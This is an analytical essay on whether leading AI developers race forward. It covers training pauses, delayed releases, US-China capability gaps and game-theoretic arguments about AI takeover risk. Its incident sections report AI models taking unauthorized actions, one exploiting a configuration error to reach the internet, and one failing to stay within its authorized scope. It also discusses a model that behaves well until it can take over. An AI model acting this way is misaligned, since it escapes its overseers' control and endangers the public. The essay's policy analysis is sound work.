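How far a rival's recklessness excuses a developer also depends on the kind of danger. Terrorists seeking help with a biological weapon will probably use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. If one such model is already freely available, a second adds fairly little risk. Models that might seize power are different because each one is a separate source of danger. If two developers each build a model with an independent 10% chance of causing a takeover, the total risk is 19%, nearly double the risk from one.

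So a clause that is reasonable for weapons could be a serious mistake for AI takeover. OpenAI requires that a change not meaningfully increase the overall risk, which should rule out most exceptions for takeover risk if the company applies the condition honestly. Anthropic's policy has no such condition on ending a delay when the company loses its lead. Anthropic's best answer is that a careful developer near the front could make everyone's models safer, for example by sharing its research, and that this could outweigh the danger from its own model.

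## What have developers done as dangerous capabilities came near?

In 2026 several developers built models that they considered dangerous, and some held back even when no written promise required it. What they held back matters for the racing forward assumption, because a developer that withholds a model from the public has still trained it. It also matters whether they held back because a model crossed a threshold, because something went wrong, or because a government insisted.

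### Keeping a finished model from the public

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. Until then, it offered them only to a limited group of partners working on cyber defence. In his reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted in full, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had waited for stronger cyber safeguards. He didn't mention a capability threshold. He added that releasing the models to everyone would have been "much more economically rational", and that the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

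Amodei thinks the wait was worthwhile because many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. But their head start was fairly short. By October, Anthropic itself said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Tech Trenches says that an unauthorized group got around the restriction and gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

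Customers' wait for Mythos doesn't seem to have slowed Anthropic's own research. By the company's measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led" rose from under 1% in February to 26% by August. Anthropic's use of AI to build AI grew faster than ever during this period, which included the four months when customers had no access to Mythos.

The US government imposed some of the other restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks in the summer to comply with export controls. Officials then decided that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, and OpenAI had to delay its full rollout and split access into tiers. We can infer little from these cases about what the companies would have chosen, but they show that a government can stop a release quickly.

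GPT-6 Astra tested a company's own threshold more directly. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began rolling the model out to selected customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities.

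The threshold mainly led OpenAI to add safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI had promised to halt development at Critical, the highest level in its framework, until it had worked out what safeguards that level required. It had 25 days to do this between its first warning and its announcement, and it paused some training in that period. Whether it kept the promise depends on whether the safeguards were good enough, which OpenAI decided for itself. OpenAI released a Critical-level model to customers almost immediately after confirming the model's level.

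OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic had withheld Mythos because it was worried about what attackers would do with a capable model. OpenAI's worry about what the model would do by itself is closer to the worry about AI takeover. But a company that shelves a release still has the finished model and can study it, improve it or use it in its own research.

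### Pausing reinforcement learning and internal use

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training itself, after incidents in which their models acted outside the limits set for them.

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to deploy, while staff strengthened the research environments and expanded monitoring. OpenAI also stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new controls.

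OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. In a statement quoted in thenote.app's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company said it was using smaller-scale training to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This sounds like a pause that Cotra would count as a departure from racing forward, since OpenAI made resuming depend on evidence rather than a date. But the run began on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Ten days would be a remarkably short time to establish whether OpenAI could control a much stronger model, but it is more plausible for a narrower question, such as whether the model would stay inside its environment during the next run.

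At the end of August, Anthropic similarly announced that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Two incidents reported in late July prompted the pause, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Anthropic said the pause applied to its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, so other training could continue.

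OpenAI's second pause was broader. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models and running them internally, so it temporarily did its own research without their help. During the pause, it looked for weaknesses in its defences and fixed some that nobody had known about. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October.

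These pauses set OpenAI back. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had halted 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two add up to 25 days, and smaller-scale training continued during at least the first. Both companies were responding to an incident, and OpenAI resumed once it believed it had fixed the weaknesses. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have paused if one of its models had become dangerous without causing an incident.

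### Delaying pretraining

Anthropic's most recent delay is different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He described the decision as proactive (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

Anthropic said it wanted the extra time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Mathur reports what it did to prepare:

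- It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders.
- It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It began checking whether major new training methods were safe, and whether staff could still monitor the resulting models, before using them.

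Moving staff may matter as much as the date. Someone who moves from pretraining to security work is no longer making models more capable, and may not go back in January. But the announced delay applies only to pretraining. Many recent gains have come from post-training, so Anthropic could keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

Amodei and his colleagues seem to have used their own judgement in delaying pretraining, and a capability threshold probably didn't trigger the decision. Anthropic disclosed the delay two weeks before it told investors, on 10 November, that it had met its threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold doesn't by itself oblige the company to delay. The decision therefore supports Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes costly decisions without being bound to, but it also means nobody can count on the company to make the same decision next time.

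#### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it internally for research aimed at making future models more capable. Anthropic can use the model for alignment, security and safety work immediately.

The rule targets the loop in which each model helps to build the next, but its effect is probably small for now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the previous one. Work that takes 14 days with the old model would take 11.7 days with the new one, so each 14-day wait delays progress by about 2.3 days. With four new models a year, the total delay is a little over nine days. If each new model doubled the researchers' speed instead, the delay would be seven days per wait, or 28 days a year. The rule would therefore slow Anthropic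 more as recursive self-improvement became stronger, but it would never stop the process.

Much also depends on what counts as safety research, which Anthropic decides for itself. A method that makes a model follow long instructions more reliably might help with alignment, but it would also make the model better at research.

### What staff and chief executives said

The training pauses came as people inside the industry were publicly calling for slower development. In the July petition "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading companies wrote that the world lacks the tools to "deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

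In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stressed that the signatories were asking for a way to coordinate later, not for a slowdown now. A company that kept training at full speed in August was therefore not ignoring its staff's request. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and took the letter as a sign that many employees expected automated AI research to accelerate soon and were terrified of what might follow. Fortune called the letter's wording careful and slightly vague. That wording probably made it easier for people to sign while still working at these companies.

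The chief executives went further on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, perhaps in as little as six months. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three other AI leaders responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI wouldn't sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the essay pointed in the right direction but said the details needed work.

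None of them promised to stop, and none said how much slower development should be. Amodei also limited his own proposal, arguing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, because otherwise projects there would pull ahead.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that favour established companies) or an election-season manoeuvre. Whether they slow down is a reasonable test of the statements, provided we look at training as well as releases.

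### What carried on

All three leading companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But according to Tech Trenches, it held back the general release of some newer models while it improved the classifiers that detect misuse. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a model called GPT-6.2 Sol by mid-November, when Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Neon* compared it with Google's latest model. We can't tell from the higher version number whether Sol was more capable than Astra.

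Google was trying to catch up. In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* described the company as having fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It then announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks:

- Argon, the most powerful of the four, came first, on 30 September.
- Carbon, which Google built for complex software engineering and long tasks, went to a limited group of cyber defenders on 28 October, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Google opened it to paying customers and developers on 10 November, the date of Koray Kavukcuoglu's announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).
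- Hydrogen, a free model, became the new default and also runs in Google Search.
- Neon followed on 18 November, when Kavukcuoglu published *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

Reports conflict about how widely Google released Argon. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini Update* (2026) says Neon replaced the four-week-old Argon as the standard model for subscribers, which would put Argon's wide release in October. Punto Informatico says only a limited number of organizations could use Argon, through the same programme that gave cyber defenders early access to Carbon. If Punto Informatico is right, Google was also keeping its strongest model from the public while it sold weaker ones.

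Google's Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon all reached customers in November, and Google doesn't appear to have announced a training pause like those at OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a company that is behind always races to catch up. It is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's support for pacing, although he had not committed Google to any particular speed. The releases don't necessarily show a rapid gain in capability, since Punto Informatico puts Neon at roughly Carbon's quality, but up to three times as fast and at 60% of the cost.

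Releases are also weak evidence of whether the chief executives meant what they said in September. A company trains a model well before releasing it, so Anthropic had presumably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 when Amodei published his essay. Decisions about new training are better evidence. Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run within about two months of the essay. OpenAI paused within about eight days of Altman's statement, but an incident forced the pause, so it doesn't show that Altman would have slowed down otherwise. Musk made no commitment that anyone could check.

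Calvin's criticism of Anthropic was partly about this contrast between words and conduct. Besides the changes to its safety policy, he pointed to its work on designing its own chips, its deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. That is a fair reply to a charge of hypocrisy, but it is less useful for judging what Anthropic will do next, because a contract signed before that call still supplies chips after it. Amodei accepted some of Calvin's other criticisms, including those of the company's draft bill, and said Anthropic could have handled these matters better.

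### Can anyone outside check?

Almost everything known about the training pauses comes from the companies that paused. Tech Trenches objects to Anthropic's pretraining delay mainly for this reason, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough. It makes the same complaint about the 14-day wait, because Amodei didn't say anyone would check it or publish a record of which research used the new model.

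In its prospectus on 26 October, Anthropic also told investors that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", to protect its weights better against theft. It listed the delay among the risks to the business. Five weeks later, with the shares on the market, Amodei presented the delay as a safety measure and a step towards pacing the frontier, and most headlines treated it as new.

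The earlier disclosure weakens the claim that the delay was a response to the wider case for pacing, because the prospectus, as Tech Trenches quotes it, mentioned only theft. But it makes the delay itself more believable, because Anthropic had no obvious reason to invent one in a legal document meant to attract investors. Even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something.

Tech Trenches also observes that Anthropic's warnings about AI tend to come close to a product launch or a share sale, though it admits it can't prove anyone planned this. The pattern is weaker than it looks because Anthropic had so many such events. Between September and November, it had three sets of model releases, a public filing and a stock market listing. About 85% of days in that period fell within ten days of one of these events, so an essay published on a random date would probably have seemed suspicious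 too.

Amodei's best answer to the verification problem is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with them. They could confirm when pretraining starts and see which projects use a new model. But METR's first stay ended on 29 October, before the run would have started under the original plan, so METR couldn't have confirmed that no run started in November. Amodei himself has conceded that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

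OpenAI's pauses are just as hard to verify. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

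OpenAI also waited until 23 October to disclose that it had resumed training on 1 October. For three weeks, its rivals could have thought it was still paused, and any rival that had slowed down to match would have continued at the slower pace after OpenAI resumed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of delay prevents companies from trusting each other to pace.

OpenAI faces this uncertainty too, and complained in November that it was making major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It has started publishing its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. If the figures are honest and up to date, a long pause should show up as a flat stretch, though a pause of 11 days probably wouldn't.

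### Which cases count against the assumption?

The restricted releases don't count against the assumption, because Cotra's definition is about training, not release. The training pauses slowed capability work somewhat.

| What was held back | Length | Who decided | Trigger | Bearing on racing forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Mythos | February to June | Anthropic | Need for better cyber safeguards | Compatible |
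| Access to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 | Several weeks for the Anthropic models | US government | Export controls and officials' view of the models' capabilities | Compatible |
| Astra's full cyber capabilities | From September | OpenAI | The Critical threshold | Compatible |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From October | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | Compatible |
| Some reinforcement learning and internal work at OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | The July incident and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Slowed it |
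| Some reinforcement learning at Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Anthropic | Two incidents | Slowed it |
| Training and internal use of OpenAI's best models | 11 days, to 1 October | OpenAI | The September incident | Slowed it |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | At least six weeks, from November | Anthropic | Higher standards that it set itself | Slowed it so far |
| Use of new Anthropic models in capability research | 14 days per model | Anthropic | Any model that advances the frontier | Slows it slightly |

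No case in the table clearly contradicts racing forward, but the record shows that competition doesn't force developers to go as fast as they can at every moment. Anthropic gave up part of a lead with Mythos, and both companies left valuable training undone for days or weeks while rivals were close behind. A scenario in which nobody at a leading company ever considers slowing down is now unrealistic.

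The thresholds that companies wrote down in advance had surprisingly little effect on what they did. OpenAI's Critical level is the only one that clearly changed a company's behavior, and its main lasting effect was to restrict some of a model's features. Incidents and executives' judgement led to most of the other changes. Cotra described a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. A developer that relies on incidents to decide when to stop would get no warning from such a model.

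Anthropic's pretraining delay comes closest to a real exception. It is voluntary, it postpones the start of a new frontier model's training, and Anthropic says it has raised the standards it must meet before going ahead. Training is scheduled to start in January, about two months before the earliest date Amodei gave in September for a rogue-agent takeover of the internet. If Anthropic starts on schedule without good evidence that it can control the new model, it will have raced forward after a short delay. If it hasn't met its standards by January and keeps waiting while its rivals train, it will have done what Cotra assumes developers won't do, at least for as long as it waits.

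## If one developer stopped, would a rival simply get there first?

If Anthropic is still holding back after January while its rivals train, it will lose ground to them, and many people would say that it will achieve nothing else. Their reasoning, which we can call the replacement argument, has four steps:

1. AI powerful enough to endanger humanity is feasible.
2. If it is feasible, somebody will build it.
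3. If one careful developer stops, somebody else will build it anyway, at about the same time.
4. So stopping changes only who gets there first.

To conclude that the careful developer shouldn't stop, we also need to believe that the world would be worse off if its rival won. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, makes a similar assumption when he writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

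The first three steps are empirical. Step 1 is about technology, and most people in this debate accept it. Step 2 is a prediction about companies and governments. Step 3 is harder to check because it concerns what rivals would do if the leader stopped, and no leader has stopped for long. We can measure how far behind the rivals are, but we also need to know how much of their progress depends on following the leader. The words "at about the same time" matter too, because if a rival arrives two years later, everyone has two more years to prepare.

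Every leading developer can argue at the same time that if it stopped, one of the others would get there first. Even if each company is right that stopping alone would change little, it doesn't follow that nothing would change if they all stopped.

### The nearest American rival

The replacement argument is most convincing when a single American company considers stopping. Amodei has said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and benchmark scores support this. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Google and Anthropic caught up about three and a half months later, in November, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and Claude Opus 4.5 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.

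Those scores are a year old, and the order has changed since. In May 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* judged that only five companies could afford to develop a cutting-edge model and that two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were in the lead. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led another index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all scored between the two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

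If Anthropic stopped permanently, at least one American rival would therefore probably surpass its last model within months. The rivals might slow down a little in response, as they did in Gan's model, but one company's restraint would not delay more capable models by much.

### How far behind is China?

A law could hold back all the American companies together, so the argument then needs a foreign rival, which in practice means China. Independent estimates of China's position mostly fall between four and nine months behind:

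- Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.
- 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, across dozens of tests.
- The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (which anyone can download) matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, as NDTV reports. For most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months.
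- American and British officials jointly assessed Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, as about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an expert interviewed by CFR.
- Tom's Hardware thinks the gap could now grow to nine months, because of new American restrictions.

Amodei wants this lead to be "as large as possible", because he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. According to Thanh Niên's *Anthropic cho rằng Mỹ có thể dẫn trước Trung Quốc 2 năm*, his company, Anthropic, claimed in 2026 that the United States could get 12 to 24 months ahead, but only if it and its allies acted quickly. That is a target, and most measurements put the current lead at about six months.

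David Sacks drew the opposite lesson from much the same numbers. Since the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", he said, "every month counts". He would be right if China kept advancing at the same speed whatever American companies did.

### How a follower gains from a leader

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, challenged that assumption in December 2026. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader, where there is less wind, and so keeps up with much less effort. It calls this "drafting" and describes several forms of it.

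In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic says it has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot, one of the accused companies, says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

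Followers also save money by waiting. American companies pay a premium for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which suppliers often sell for much less a few months later. A follower can skip experiments that failed for the leader and copy methods that worked. It can also learn from researchers' blog posts and gossip, or steal secrets and model weights.

ChinaTalk's estimate of these effects starts from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP found that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese labs. Based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. IFP then estimated, partly from experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the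 gap others have measured.

China is about 6 to 7 months behind, and without drafting the gap would be about 13 to 14 months. ChinaTalk suggests the true figures may be higher. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models internal for months, which might add two months to the lead. Drafting also includes more than distillation.

Little evidence supports the middle step. ChinaTalk calls the evidence on distillation scarce and says other estimates vary quite a lot. The conversion from computing power to months is also uncertain. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months.

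### Would an American slowdown slow China too?

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the United States limits what companies can use, such as computing power or AI that automates AI research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it.

Giving up a large share of computing power slows progress less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage, or four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, which is about 3.25 months per doubling. If American companies gave up half of their computing power, their lead before drafting would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If drafting still removed half of that lead, they would end up nearly five months ahead instead of 6.5. If it still removed the full 6.5 months, they would be just over three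 months ahead. These figures assume a single cut. If the United States stopped its companies from adding computing power while China kept adding it, the lead would shrink every year and eventually disappear.

In the other kind of slowdown, companies keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each model. Suppose drafting saves China six months, and American companies hold every model back for an extra six months. Chinese companies would then have six fewer months of new models to learn from, so America's true lead may stay the same or even widen. But the American companies would still be racing forward, because they would be building new models as fast as before.

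ChinaTalk doesn't analyse a complete stop, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If Chinese companies kept their present pace after the Americans stopped, they would pass the last American model in about 7 months. At the slower pace that IFP's estimate implies for companies without a leader to follow, they would take 13 or 14 months. Keeping what they had already copied would tend to shorten the time, while a shortage of chips would tend to lengthen it. Either way, they would get there eventually. The replacement argument is therefore stronger against a permanent halt by one country than against a slowdown of a few months.

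#### Objections to the drafting argument

ChinaTalk first considers the objection that Chinese companies are more efficient and would do well without copying. DeepSeek's methods for getting more out of fewer chips are real innovations. But citing Epoch's Anson Ho, ChinaTalk argues that there is little reason to expect companies with less computing power to make such discoveries faster, since they can run fewer experiments. Americans can also adopt whatever the Chinese discover. This seems right about the average pace, though one unexpected breakthrough could still disrupt it.

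Another objection is that American companies are already cutting off distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says testers' success at recovering a model's hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. ChinaTalk doubts that this will end the practice. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers. When Claude writes software on a customer's machine, its reasoning is hidden, but a rival can still train on its visible actions.

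This second objection is a bigger problem for the argument than it first appears. The better the defences work, the less an American slowdown would slow China any further, because China would already have lost most of what it was copying. It would start from further behind but then advance through its own research. We therefore can't credit the drafting argument with months of lead that the campaign against distillation already protects.

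Recent delays in China suggest that the dependence is real. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. A new American rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot reportedly expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and neither company has confirmed them.

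In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that blocking distillation mainly hurts Chinese developers' post-training, and so the smaller updates between flagship models. Losing foreign chips hurts the large pretraining runs. Another analyst, Paul Triolo, called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain such runs.

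Some people in China also worry that copying can't put them ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. The reported reasons were to avoid angering the White House and that distillation would at best keep closing the gap with those companies, while making it hard to overtake them. If more companies follow ByteDance, China may fall further behind at first and become a more independent rival later.

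#### How large a lead would be enough?

Even if the United States could keep its lead through a slowdown, American officials may not feel safe enough to try one. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be and getting no clear answer.

She argues that people keep finding new reasons to think China is winning, many of them irrelevant to a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Chinese researchers also aren't leaving America in large numbers. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

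If no lead ever counts as large enough, step 3 is no longer an empirical claim, because no measurement would lead anyone to abandon it. A government could avoid this by stating in advance what lead would be large enough, such as nine months on a published index, and how much of that lead it would be willing to give up for safety.

### Is winning worth the risk?

Even if a rival would get there first, a country might still do better to hold back, depending on what it would win. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for a national race to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid one.

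Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that three dangers follow.

The first is war. If China believed that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it would have a strong reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only in three cases. China might not understand the danger, but then there would be no race to win. It might not know how far the project had got, but a project on this scale would be very hard to hide. Or it might think it was likely enough to win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem either,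 because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the technology.

The second danger is that the country loses control of its AI. A system able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers. The AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly to give one country a decisive advantage before others could respond, and that would leave researchers little time to develop new ways to control it.

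Finally, such a system would give whoever controlled it the same advantage over their own country as over others. A handful of officials or executives could ignore courts and elections, so an American victory might end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

#### The payoffs

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which racing still looks sensible. The United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers loss of control and Chinese dominance each as bad as human extinction. It builds the system because a 10% risk is lower than a 20% risk.

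The answer depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance as being as bad as extinction. Suppose instead that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the chance of extinction would be 2% and the chance of Chinese dominance would be 18%. Building the system would then be the better choice only if Chinese dominance were at least 44% as bad as extinction, without counting any harm from an American victory. Anything that made China less likely to succeed alone, such as having no leader to follow, would raise that threshold.

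In the example, China's decision doesn't depend on America's. Katzke and Futerman think that in reality it would, and that the two countries face a "trust dilemma". In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does.

With these payoffs, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will too is above about 11%. But the payoffs are invented. If racing alone were worth 9, that chance would have to be above 50%, and if it were worth more than 10, the country would race even if its rival were certain to hold back. So people who disagree about whether restraint is rational may disagree only about how good it would be to win.

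#### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He also argued that only a healthy lead would leave room for mistakes during the dangerous period when superintelligence arrives, and that only American leadership could realistically produce a regime to stop its spread.

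In an essay about two possible outcomes in 2028, Anthropic makes the related argument that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules and norms. It also warns that if the two countries were nearly level, companies would rush to release new models and spend less time testing them. On this reasoning, holding back would make development less careful by creating a close race.

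These are good reasons for wanting a lead, but a lead helps safety only if the leader is willing to slow down and give up some of it. Aschenbrenner's margin for error disappears if the leader can't give up even a month of its lead. The United States can also lengthen its lead without its own companies going faster, by restricting chips and distillation.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If AI became powerful enough to make all of those irrelevant, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

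Coming second is tolerable unless superintelligence gives the winner a decisive advantage, and in that case all three of Katzke and Futerman's dangers are at their worst. This makes racing hard to defend, though an advocate can reply that the dangers would be just as bad if China raced alone, which is the ending that *AI 2027* left out. That reply is partly persuasive, but the advocate would need evidence that China would race alone.

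Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) describes Chinese policy as more concerned with efficiency, lower costs and self-sufficiency in chips, and describes China as leading in physical AI, such as robots. Chinese companies might still reach superintelligence by following American ones, but a government focused on putting robots in factories is under less pressure to take risks at the frontier. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American sprint to superintelligence could provoke China into racing too.

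### Does somebody always build it?

Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, questioned step 2 more generally in her 2022 essay *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*, arguing that people wrongly assume somebody will always build a valuable technology. Societies have slowed or avoided many such technologies, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some kinds of medical research, often without a treaty. In a later article for *Time*, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where someone who runs because a neighbour might run only makes it more likely that everybody falls in.

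One of her examples is the genetic modification of humans, which might make a country more competitive but which hardly any country has pursued. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He had shown that it could be done, but no race followed. If the replacement argument held here, other countries would have hurried to catch up, and China would have protected its lead.

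The example refutes the claim that somebody always builds whatever is possible and useful, but gene editing was much easier to give up than AI would be. A country that edited embryos would wait decades for any economic benefit, while AI companies earn billions of dollars from a new model within months. No company had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on equipment whose cost it could recover only by editing embryos.

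Restraint over human gene editing can also survive an occasional violation. He Jiankui's experiment put a few children at risk, and the authorities could punish him afterwards and deter others. Restraint over AI might have to work every time, because if one developer secretly trained a model that could overpower humanity, there might be nobody left in a position to punish the developer.

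## What rules would hold every developer back, and how much time would they buy?

If one secret project could undo everyone else's restraint, promises by individual companies aren't enough. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed principles for an American law that would bind every frontier developer. A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed limits for the companies to agree among themselves. Neither plan would halt development, and people who want a halt think both would buy far too little time.

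### A law that could stop a training run

Amodei named five elements that he thinks any effective law needs, and called them an early outline. Three of them would let outsiders see what a company is doing:

- Risk assessment. A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models as well.
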